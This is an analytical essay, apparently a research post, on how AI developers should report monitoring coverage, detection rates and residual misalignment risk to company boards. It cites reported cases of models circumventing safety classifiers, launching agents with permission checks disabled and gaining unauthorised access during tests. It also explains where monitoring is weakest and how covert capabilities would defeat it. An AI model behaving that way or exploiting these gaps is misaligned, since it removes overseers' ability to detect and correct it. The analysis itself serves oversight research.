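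Motive can distort how people read evidence even when they have the relevant knowledge. Ovarian cancer screening has no survival benefit and does considerable harm, and no medical organisation recommends it. But 58% of the 401 American gynaecologists surveyed in *US gynecologists' estimates and beliefs regarding ovarian cancer screening's effectiveness* (Wegwarth and Gigerenzer, 2018) said that they regularly recommended it. These doctors overestimated its benefit and underestimated its harms. The survey can't show whether they recommended screening because they misjudged the evidence, or misjudged it because they were used to recommending screening.

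Involvement in a project may have a similar effect. Dannenberg, Zitzelsberger and Tavoni (2017), in *Climate negotiators' and scientists' assessments of the climate negotiations*, surveyed 656 experts in climate policy and found that those more involved in the negotiations tended to be more optimistic about them. They concluded that involvement changed people's views and that optimists were also more likely to stay involved. On the board of an AI company, directors may likewise become more optimistic about the company's approach to safety, and those who lose faith in it may leave.

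Officials may also understand a figure and still prefer a less informative one. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*, Gigerenzer recalls presenting clearer ways to report risks to the US National Cancer Institute. Two officials praised the idea in private but said they would not adopt it, because a benefit of 0.1% instead of 25% would make poor headlines before an election. This is one person's account, but lessons in statistics would not solve the problem it describes.

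### Reading a vague phrase to suit oneself

Probability phrases leave more room for readers' prior views to affect their interpretation. Wintle and colleagues report that in the IPCC experiments, people's readings of the phrases varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. A likely reason is that "unlikely" can mean many numbers, so readers can pick one that fits what they already think. An executive who wants to release a model might read it as 2% and a sceptical regulator as 30%, without either noticing that they had made a choice.

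The evidence that people's views affect how they interpret probability phrases is mixed. Wintle and colleagues found no link between political orientation and people's best estimates for phrases from intelligence reports. But they asked only how liberal or conservative people were, which may have had little to do with their views on, say, the war in Afghanistan. Asking about foreign policy would have been a closer match for the questions about climate beliefs.

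Giving a number leaves less room for this kind of reading, because a director who is told "2%" can't honestly report having read "30%". The director can still disbelieve it, as many of the policymakers in Paris apparently did, but the board can at least see the disagreement and ask what it is based on.

### What short training can fix

The strongest evidence that experts' errors are avoidable comes from the results of training. Gigerenzer reports that 21% of a group of gynaecologists understood what a positive mammogram meant before a one-hour lecture, and 87% did afterwards. *Many Medical Students Don't Understand Statistics*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that medical students answered an average of 90% of questions correctly after a short course. One of the researchers said that as little as 90 minutes of training could bring a substantial improvement.

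How long the benefit of training lasts depends partly on what the course teaches. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer describe a computer tutorial that taught some people to put percentages into Bayes' rule and others to turn percentages into natural frequencies. Five weeks later, the median score was 15% in the first group and 90% in the second. In a classroom version for medical students, teaching natural frequencies also worked better when the researchers tested the students two months later.

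These results are impressive, but the researchers mostly tested the kind of problem they had just taught. Better scores don't show that doctors then gave patients better advice. A lesson on false alarms also wouldn't teach directors which safety tests to trust or make them more willing to delay a profitable release. Still, the lesson would take directors only an hour, and a developer could replace the mammograms with examples from its own monitors.

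### From patients to boards

None of these studies tested a company's board or a regulator reviewing a safety case. The Paris experiment and the 2015 study of executives come closest, and neither gives much reason to expect senior people to avoid the errors the public makes. Unless a developer has evidence to the contrary, it should therefore assume that directors may confuse a detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, or interpret "unlikely" in very different ways.

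Groups that make the same errors in reading risk don't always benefit from the same remedies. Natural frequencies helped physicians far more than they helped executives, whose improvement could have been due to chance. Showing every climate model's results helped policymakers but not MBA students. A format that works for patients is worth trying with directors, but a developer can't assume it will work as well.

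Boards also decide under different conditions from most participants in these experiments, who answered alone, in one sitting, and with nothing to lose. Directors can question the people who wrote a safety case, hire an adviser and postpone a decision, so they have more chances to discover a mistake, though they may overlook it if their money or reputation is at stake. Discussion helps only if each person says what they think the estimate means. Sherman Kent's colleagues discussed and approved the phrase "serious possibility" without telling each other what they took it to mean.

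## How should monitoring coverage be reported?

The statement "we monitor 90% of our agents' activity" gives the monitoring coverage but not the detection rate. It therefore doesn't show that the developer would catch 90% of any harm, though a director may well read it that way. "Monitor" is also ambiguous, since a developer might use the word for keeping logs that nobody reads.

### From the log to the response

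For monitoring to limit harm, the developer has to log what an agent did, a monitor has to examine the log and flag the harmful part, and a person has to read the alert and respond in time. Harmful episodes can drop out at every step. In an invented example, agents cause 1,000 harmful episodes, spread evenly across everything they do:

| Step | Share that gets through | Episodes left |
|---|---|---|
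| The developer logs the episode | 90% | 900 |
| A monitor examines the log | 50% | 450 |
| The monitor flags the episode | 80% | 360 |
| A person reads the alert | 25% | 90 |

A person learns of only 9% of the harmful episodes, even though the developer could truthfully tell its board that it logs 90% of activity, or that its monitor has a detection rate of 80%. If that person reads the alerts a month late, the damage may already be done.

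*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary on the company's report, describes an incident involving an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. The deletion itself alerted people. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a record.

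Developers estimate detection rates with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts made to include harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, criticises how developers publicly report detection rates. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged these transcripts, but not how often they passed later filters and reached a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This 100% detection rate covers only problems employees had noticed, so it isn't very informative if they notice only the obvious ones.

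Later filters can discard many of the real cases a monitor catches. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report shows that its second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discards many real cases, in two instances most of those the monitor had caught. This may be a sensible trade-off, because researchers read only about 50 transcripts a week and could not get through thousands of false alarms. But a board that sees only the first-stage detection rate will overestimate how many real cases reach a person. A safety case should also give the total number of alerts, because reading 50 out of 60 is very different from reading 50 out of 5,000.

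Developers' monitoring figures sometimes look comparable but measure different steps. *Can AI Go Rogue?*, besthub.dev's summary of METR's report on four developers, states that less than 0.1% of agent traffic evades OpenAI's monitors and that Anthropic's monitoring captures over 80% in artificial scenarios. OpenAI's figure appears to describe coverage, while Anthropic's describes detection, so they can't be used to rank the two companies. A director who didn't know this might conclude that OpenAI misses 0.1% of harmful acts and Anthropic misses up to 20%.

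A developer should report both the time from the incident to the alert and the time from the alert to a decision, because people may be slow to notice a problem or slow to act on it. A US congressman's letter to Anthropic about its cybersecurity incidents (Casar, 2026) gives an example of each. By Anthropic's account, the earliest of the three incidents it disclosed in July took place in April and went undetected for about three months, until a search that began on July 23. At OpenAI, a team noticed models communicating without authorisation in late May but did not escalate the significance of what it saw.

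### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's August report gives unusually detailed figures for its monitoring of AI use inside the company. Two AI monitors review activity after it happens. One reads only what a model writes, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the prompts the model received. The table is based on thezvi's condensed quotation from the report and shows the situation on July 15, 2026. A scaffold is the software that lets a model work as an agent, and tools are programs the model can use, for example to run commands or edit files.

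| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | Output | All |
| Output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompts and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and output | 0.2% |
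| All traffic | Prompts and output | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor that reads prompts also examines everything the other monitor flags. Both cover "most" internal users. Anthropic excludes some non-coding work from this monitoring but logs most of that work. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the same percentages but applies the 0.02% to "all other" traffic.

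Anthropic describes the activity in the top row as having "no subsampling", which means that the monitor reads all of it. Even thezvi, a specialist who had read all 186 pages, was unsure what the phrase implied, and a director could easily think it means the monitor reads none of it. "The monitor reads all of this" would be clearer.

The rates are also out of date. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. A board should check the date of any coverage figure, because a developer can change its sampling much faster than it publishes reports.

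The commentary claims that all the cyber incidents behind the raised misalignment rating happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. This is plausible for the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. The company's monitoring includes transcripts of its tests as well as ordinary work, and an agent in a cybersecurity test uses tools but probably not the usual coding scaffold. The claim is harder to believe of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which the commentary treats as the main reason for the new rating, because the institute ran them itself. thezvi's account of the monitoring doesn't include the claim, so the commentary is its only source.

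If the claim is correct for the three July incidents, it is unsurprising that routine monitoring missed them, because a random 0.2% sample of test runs would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any of them.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose a developer's agents complete a million tasks a month. A monitor examines all of the 900,000 everyday coding tasks, but only 0.2% of the 100,000 tasks in which agents test other models or work with unusual tools. The developer can truthfully report that it examines 90% of tasks, but if all the harmful episodes occur in the smaller group, the relevant coverage is 0.2%.

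Harm probably won't be spread evenly. Unusual work tends to have fewer established controls, and an agent in a cybersecurity test has both the tools and the instructions to break into systems. A developer may also sample some activity lightly because it expects little harm there. If that expectation is wrong, it will go uncorrected for a long time.

A whole class of activity can also lose its protection while average coverage barely changes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' exchanges for eleven months. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached the normal review. These filters protect against misuse, but a developer could lose a misalignment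 monitor in the same way.

Coverage also depends on the unit of measurement. The commentary reports that roughly half of the tokens (small pieces of text) in agent scaffolds reach the monitor that reads prompts. This share can exceed the 25% sampling rate, probably because an agent's earlier steps reappear in its later prompts and have several chances of being sampled. But monitoring half of the text does not mean monitoring half of the tasks, because one very long task can contain more text than a hundred short ones. A short task can do just as much harm as a long one.

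### The chance of catching at least one episode

Coverage and the detection rate can be combined into a figure that is closer to what a board wants to know. If a monitor examines a share *c* of activity and flags a share *d* of the harmful episodes it examines, it catches any one harmful episode with probability *c* × *d*. It misses that episode with probability 1 − *cd*. It misses all of *n* independent episodes with probability (1 − *cd*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one is:

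1 − (1 − *cd*)^*n*

With 25% coverage and an 80% detection rate, *cd* is 20%. The chance of missing ten episodes in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, which leaves about an 89% chance of catching at least one. With 0.2% coverage, *cd* is only 0.16%, and the chance of catching at least one falls to 1.6%. The next table applies the same detection rate to each of Anthropic's sampling rates. The 80% is an assumption, and the results are not estimates of how well Anthropic's monitoring works.

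| Share examined | Chance of catching one given episode | Chance of catching at least one of ten | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | Over 99.99% | 2 |
| 25% | 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 4% | 34% | 74 |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 1.6% | About 1,900 |
| 0.02% | 0.016% | 0.16% | About 19,000 |

Sampling a quarter of activity is therefore quite effective against frequent behaviour, while sampling 0.2% works only against behaviour so common that somebody would probably notice it anyway. If a later filter discards half of the real cases, the effective detection rate falls from 80% to 40%. At 25% coverage, this lowers the chance of catching at least one of ten episodes from 89% to 65%.

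A director may find it easier to think about how many harmful episodes would happen before one is noticed. If monitoring covers a fraction *c* of episodes and detects a fraction *d* of the harmful ones it covers, the first catch comes, on average, at harmful episode number 1/(*cd*). When *d* is 80%, that is the fifth harmful episode at 25% coverage and the 625th at 0.2%.

### When the formula is too optimistic

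Anthropic's August report relies partly on monitors having repeated chances to detect a problem. In thezvi's paraphrase, a model would have to think about a catastrophic action so much before succeeding that monitors would catch it at least once. thezvi doubts this, and the formula shows how much the argument depends on those chances being independent.

Suppose an agent commits all ten harmful acts during one task, and the monitor samples whole tasks. The monitor then has one chance to select the acts, not ten, so at 25% coverage it has at most a 25% chance of catching any of them, however obvious they are. If the monitor samples single outputs at a rate of 0.2%, a task with 200 outputs has about a 33% chance of having at least one examined, but that output may look innocent without the other 199.

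A monitor can also miss the same kind of harm every time. An 80% detection rate might mean that the monitor has an 80% chance of detecting any harmful episode, or that it always detects four kinds of harm out of five and always misses the fifth. If all ten episodes are of one kind, and each kind is equally likely, the second monitor has about a 75% chance of catching at least one at 25% coverage, compared with 89% for the first. More episodes would barely help, because its chance cannot exceed 80%. A developer should therefore give a detection rate for each important kind of harm, particularly those its monitor detects least reliably.

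If a single act can do irreversible damage, the relevant figure is the chance of stopping the first act, not the chance of catching at least one of ten. Monitoring after the event cannot stop that first act, but controls that check an action before it happens can. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, several of the examples of Fable 5.1 trying to get around a restriction end with such a control blocking the command. Anthropic also believes its cybersecurity incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. A board should see which irreversible actions the developer blocks in advance, separately from the monitoring figures.

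The formula also assumes that harmful episodes are as likely to fall within the sample as harmless ones. A system that tries to avoid detection breaks this assumption, and the real chance of catching it may be close to zero even if average coverage is high. Anthropic acknowledged a version of this problem in April, noting that an absence of warning signs would not be sufficient evidence of alignment if a misaligned model acted only in ways that would stay unnoticed for months. The company thought it very unlikely that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 would follow such a strategy without earlier failures revealing it.

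Monitoring results may become less reassuring as models improve. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Detection rates measured on older or clumsier attacks could therefore overstate how often monitoring would catch a newer model.

thezvi recommends giving every output at least a small random chance of examination, so that no activity is completely safe from the monitor. This is a good principle, but a very small chance does little against rare acts. At 0.02%, it would take about 19,000 episodes to make a catch likely.

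### What "none found" supports

Developers often report that monitoring found no cases of some serious behaviour. How reassuring this is depends on how many cases the monitor could have found. Under the rule of three, if a search of *n* independent cases finds no harm, the true rate is probably no higher than about 3/*n*.

The rule estimates the highest rate, *p*, at which a search would still have a 5% chance of finding nothing. The chance of finding nothing in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is a 95% upper bound, since any higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing an empty search. In the earlier bank example, 200 test tasks without a deletion gave a bound of 3/200, or about 1 in 67.

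This assumes that the search recognises every harmful case it examines. If it recognises only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). Suppose agents complete a million tasks and the monitor finds no harmful ones:

| Share examined | Detection rate | Highest likely rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 15 per million tasks |
| 25% | 10% | 120 per million tasks |
| 0.2% | 80% | About 1,900 per million tasks |
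| 0.2% | 10% | 15,000 per million tasks |

The developer could write "we found no harmful tasks" in all four cases, although the highest likely rate of such tasks differs by a factor of 1,000. Nobody can calculate this upper bound without knowing the detection rate. The bound also applies only to activity like the sample, so a thorough search of everyday coding is little evidence about cybersecurity tests.

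### "Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions"

Anthropic's system card reports that monitoring caught rare cases of the new model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with permission checks disabled. These occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". A completion is a single model output, and an agent may produce hundreds during one task.

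The published percentage is a share of completions, so a reader can't work out the rate per task from it. A director could easily misread it as "fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks goes wrong". If a task took 200 completions on average, and no task contained more than one such case, 0.01% of completions would be 1 in 50 tasks. The 200 is invented, and the real rate per task could be much lower.

Anthropic also omits the number of monitored completions both times it gives the figure. The figure would allow up to 10 cases in 100,000 completions, or up to 1,000 in 10 million. It includes only the cases that monitoring found, so if monitoring missed half of all cases, the true rate would be twice as high. Most monitored completions probably come from the activity that Anthropic examines in full. If so, the percentage mainly describes everyday agent work and might barely change if behaviour in a lightly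 sampled class were far worse.

Anthropic gave the same limit, "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", in its system card for Claude Opus 5 and described the rate as comparable to that of Mythos 5. The rate could fall tenfold, from 0.009% to 0.0009%, without changing that wording. The newer card adds that Fable 5.1 seems to circumvent restrictions at a rate "probably below" that of Mythos 5, but counts and dates would let a board see the trend for itself. They would also help it interpret a rise, because a developer that doubles its coverage should expect to find about twice as many cases even if its agents behave as before.

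The new system card also reports that monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. Using the rule of three to put a bound on how often these behaviours occur requires the number of completions and a detection rate for each behaviour. With 10 million independent completions and an 80% detection rate, the bound would be about 1 in 2.7 million. With a 1% detection rate, which is conceivable for a model that quietly does mediocre work, it would be about 1 in 33,000.

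Even those figures would be too favourable, because completions from the same task are not independent. Long-term deception might also be visible only across many completions, so the number of tasks or projects examined would be a better sample size. Anthropic notes that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught the recent cybersecurity incidents, which is a good reason to treat "none found" as the result of a particular search.

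### 141,006 runs of what?

Anthropic reported finding three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In a letter of September 2, Casar, a politician, asked what period, models and types of test those runs covered, in effect asking for what statisticians call the reference class. He complained that the company's reply of August 24 had not fully answered the question.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000. But a model can break into a real organisation's systems during a test only if the test gives it a way to reach them. If 1,500 of the runs had internet access (an invented figure), the rate among runs where an incident was possible would be 1 in 500. thezvi wrote as though the AI had unintended internet access in all 141,006 runs, while Casar's letter describes them only as runs that Anthropic reviewed. A careful reader and a congressman's office could thus understand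 the same number differently.

A larger search doesn't solve this. Dividing the four incidents known after Anthropic's later search by the roughly 481 million transcripts in it gives about 1 in 120 million, which seems far safer than 1 in 47,000. But the rate fell because the denominator grew, not because the models became safer, and perhaps most of the added transcripts were ones in which no such incident could have happened.

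Casar also asked how many times in the past year a model used inside Anthropic acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment in which it was supposed to work. The answer to that would be a count, and the answer to the question about the 141,006 runs would be the number to divide such a count by. A developer could answer both kinds of question like this: "Between January and July, we ran 60,000 cybersecurity tests on these three models. In 1,500 of them, the model could reach the internet. In four of those, it gained access to another organisation's systems."

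### The figures a board needs

For each major class of activity, directors need to know how much of it there is, what share a monitor examines, how often realistic test attacks reach a person, how long a response takes and what the monitoring found. They don't need every sampling rule. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* similarly recommends reporting coverage by type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the time lag. The share reaching a person is more useful to a board than the monitor's own detection rate, because it accounts for attacks that the monitor flags but later filters discard.

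The classes should include the one with the lowest coverage, even if it is small. An invented monthly summary might look like this:

| | Everyday coding | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 900,000 | 20,000 |
| Share a monitor examines | 25% | 0.2% |
| Share of test attacks, among those examined, that reach a person | 60% | 60% |
| Usual time from act to response | 2 days | 2 days |
| Harmful tasks found | 0 | 0 |
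| Harmful tasks that monitoring could have missed (95% upper bound) | About 20 | About 2,500 |

If the developer reported only the totals, the board would read that a monitor examines 24% of tasks and has found no harm. If it reported the two classes side by side, a director could see that the monitor examined only 40 of the 20,000 safety tests, and could ask how much work it would take to examine the rest. In this case, examining them would increase the monitor's workload by about 9%. If the monitor still found nothing, the upper bound for safety tests would fall from about 2,500 harmful tasks a month to about 5.

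## Should residual misalignment risk be stated as a number?

Monitoring data can put an upper limit on how often agents could be doing harm unnoticed, but nobody can yet calculate the chance that a misaligned model will cause a catastrophe. A developer can still give a range for that chance, say whose judgement it is, and rate the strength of the evidence separately. A board would learn more from this than from the word "low", and it would be more honest than a single precise figure.

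### What a number allows

Suppose a board has decided to accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a certain harm. A director can compare an estimate of 1 in 50,000 with that limit, but can't do the same with a rating of "low". The director can also add numerical estimates together, which isn't possible with verbal ratings. If the company runs five systems that each carry a 1 in 50,000 chance per year, the total is about 1 in 10,000, which reaches the board's limit.

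Numbers also let people check a forecaster's record. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower scores are better. If a serious security incident occurred, a developer that had forecast a 5% chance of it would score 0.90, and one that had forecast 60% would score 0.16. One result proves little, but a board could use a few dozen to judge whether to trust the developer's forecasts. This can't work directly for catastrophes, because it would take about 3,000 years without one to show from the record alone that the yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000.

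The space shuttle program shows both the danger and the value of stating risk as a number. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 missions. At the managers' rate, the chance of losing even one would have been about 1 in 740. The managers' estimate was badly wrong, but because it was specific, others could show that it was wrong.

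Undefined labels are much harder to correct. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 report retroactively changed one of February's ratings from "very low" to "low". Without numbers, readers can't easily tell how far the company's estimate moved, or whether only its use of the words changed.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers should put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and update it as they learn more. They respond to the objection that critics would attack any published figure by saying that this is largely the point. They also want an estimate of the total risk, including dangers nobody has thought of, rather than only a list of known dangers. They are hardly neutral, since they expect honest figures to discredit the developers' plans, but a developer that disagrees could answer them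 by publishing its own figures.

### How other industries set limits

Britain's best-known limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. According to HSE's document on nuclear power stations, these limits originated in the 1986 report of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk and said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk.

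HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach beyond nuclear power. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as generally unacceptable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public when someone else imposes the risk on them. Below about 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these limits, the operator must still reduce the risk where it reasonably can.

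Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry often gets such targets wrong. The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose a system had a 1 in 20 chance each year of killing 1,000 people in Britain, which has a population of about 70 million. Each person's own risk would be about 1 in 1.4 million a year, which is "broadly acceptable" by the limit for individuals. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for large accidents, under which a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 of a single accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable. The imaginary system's risk would be 250 times that limit.

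Aviation has a stricter target. Under American and European guidance for large aircraft, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", defined as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, of which roughly a tenth came from failures of the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one in 10 million for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them.

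No manufacturer could confirm such a figure by test flights, because that would take about 3 billion hours (over 340,000 years) of flying without a failure. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the number of backups. This works reasonably well for pumps and wires, but software doesn't wear out, and a design error can affect every copy at once. Aviation guidance therefore requires more rigorous development of software whose errors would be more dangerous, rather than a probability of error. An AI model is more like this software than like a pump, so the aviation target is weaker support for numerical limits in AI than it first appears.

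### Thresholds for AI

The best-known proposal is meant to keep some of the benefits of a numerical limit without depending on unreliable estimates. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which model capabilities would push risk above that limit. Companies would base day-to-day decisions mainly on those capabilities, which are easier to test. If risk estimates became more reliable, companies could use the risk limit more directly in their decisions. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the limit.

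Ziosi and colleagues mention two other proposals from 2025, by Wisakanto and colleagues and by Campos and colleagues, which adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation. Ziosi and colleagues say established risk methods are still used comparatively little for frontier AI.

Developers have adopted capability thresholds, mostly without first setting an acceptable level of risk. Collman and colleagues reviewed frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between December 2023 and March 2025. None included an acceptable level of residual risk or a process for estimating probabilities. Later documents contain numbers, such as OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage and xAI's limit on lying in a benchmark, but neither is a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe.

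A threshold also constrains a company only if the company can't easily move it. Anthropic's August report updated the definitions of its thresholds for automated research and new biological and chemical weapons. thezvi expects developers to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A change can be justified, but a board should see the old limit beside the new one and know whether the latest model would have crossed the old one.

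### Why a number could mislead

Developers have no past catastrophes to count, and a record of small AI incidents doesn't show how often such incidents would become disasters. The systems also change quickly. Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because nobody knows whether AI that improves AI will suddenly produce far more dangerous systems.

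Test results are also hard to convert into a probability. Cotra notes that training may only have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind may make the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate.

Expert judgement could fill some of these gaps, but experts disagree widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, debated threats to humanity. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Months of debate did little to reduce their disagreement. Both groups also thought it very unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal standard at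 the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. That doesn't show which group is right about extinction, but it is a reason to distrust a precise figure from either.

A very small number can also hide the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, divide the risk into two parts:

Risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

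Suppose a safety case concludes that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10 million. The board is 99% sure that the argument is sound, and thinks the chance would be 1 in 1,000 if it were not. The 1% chance that the argument is unsound then contributes 1 in 100,000, which is almost all of the overall risk and about 100 times the figure in the safety case. Searching for flaws in the argument could therefore change the board's estimate substantially, while more precise calculations within the argument would hardly change it.

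These objections apply to words as well, so they are better reasons to give a wide range than to avoid numbers.

### Can confidence in an argument be calculated?

If doubt about the argument matters this much, measuring it would help. Suppose a safety case needs five premises to be true, and reviewers are 90% confident in each. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59%. That chance rises to 90% if the premises all depend on the same fact and would fail together, and falls to 50% if no two would ever fail together. Reviewers therefore need to know how the premises are connected, which is often harder to judge than the premises themselves.

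Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in an assurance argument. *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) found little evidence that any of them gave trustworthy results. The researchers who proposed a method had usually shown that it gave a plausible answer in one example, but had not tested it in an experiment or against past cases. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible answers, and recommended further validation before anyone used them to help approve a critical system.

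In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to state confidence as a number for an argument that a model was not capable enough to help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but the attempt helped improve the safety case. They also used language models in place of a panel of experts to estimate confidence in individual premises, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though they can still be wrong.

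For now, the calculation seems more useful to the people writing a safety case than to those approving it. A writer who has to choose between 70% and 95% for a premise may notice that nobody has tested that premise. A director who receives "83% confidence" can't tell whether the figure came from good evidence or from a questionable formula.

### Anthropic's three factors

Anthropic's August report has the structure of a calculation but almost none of the numbers. As thezvi explains, it defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned models after safeguards. It then divides the dangers it covers into three kinds of misalignment, and breaks each down as follows:

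Risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

The first kind is misalignment that Anthropic already has reason to think exists. The other two kinds are unknown and severe. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations, while "context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The table gives the ratings from the headings of the Anthropic report's main claims.

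| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already thought likely | "low" | "likely" |
| Unknown, pervasive | "very unlikely" | No separate rating | "somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, context-dependent | No separate rating | "low" | "likely" |

This structure is useful because it shows which claim to question. A director who accepts that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely can still ask why safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to contain it. thezvi doubts even that rating, because pervasive misalignment that is still unknown must already have escaped the company's checks.

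But nobody can multiply the words. "Expected harm" is also ambiguous, because it usually includes the probability that the harm occurs. A reader who combined the "low" in the bottom row with a further probability might count the probability of harm twice.

In a simplified example, a developer rates both the probability of misalignment and the unmitigated fraction as "low". Two directors read the same report:

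| | First director | Second director |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of misalignment | 1% | 10% |
| Fraction unmitigated | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of unmitigated harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The two people's results differ a hundredfold, although both agree with everything in the report. If the board's limit were 1 in 1,000, the first person would approve the system and the second would refuse it. A third such factor would make the difference a thousandfold.

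A reader's errors in interpreting "low" seem unlikely to cancel out, because people in the 2009 IPCC experiment each interpreted a phrase in much the same way from one sentence to the next. A director who takes "low" to mean 10% will probably do so every time it appears, so the differences between readers will grow with each multiplication.

### Why so much depends on covert capabilities

Putting numbers on the factors would not be enough if one mistake could make several of the numbers wrong. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to thezvi, the evidence for this is that they do badly in tests of reasoning without a visible trace, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave.

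Most of the other claims depend on the claim that the model has limited ability to hide its reasoning and actions. Anthropic infers that severe misalignment is improbable partly because it has not seen any, and that safeguards would probably work partly because monitors would notice an attempt. Both inferences would be weaker if the model could hide what it was thinking and doing. METR's reviewers also thought the risk was low mainly because of limited capabilities. The claim is difficult to test because a model with strong covert capabilities might conceal them during the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

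Invented numbers show how much this matters:

| | No strong covert capabilities | Strong covert capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the true situation | 95% | 5% |
| Probability of severe misalignment | 1% | 10% |
| Fraction unmitigated | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of unmitigated harm | 0.1% | 9% |

The overall chance is 95% × 0.1% + 5% × 9%, or about 0.55% (roughly 1 in 180). More than four-fifths of it comes from the situation the developer considers 5% likely.

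A developer that averaged each factor separately would get less than half the correct figure. The average probability of misalignment is 1.45% and the average unmitigated fraction is 14%, which multiply to about 0.2%, or 1 in 490. The product is too low because misalignment is most likely in the situation where safeguards work worst. A safety case should therefore give the risk twice, once assuming that its most important premise is true and once assuming that it is false, along with the chance that it is false.

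### Between a word and a single number

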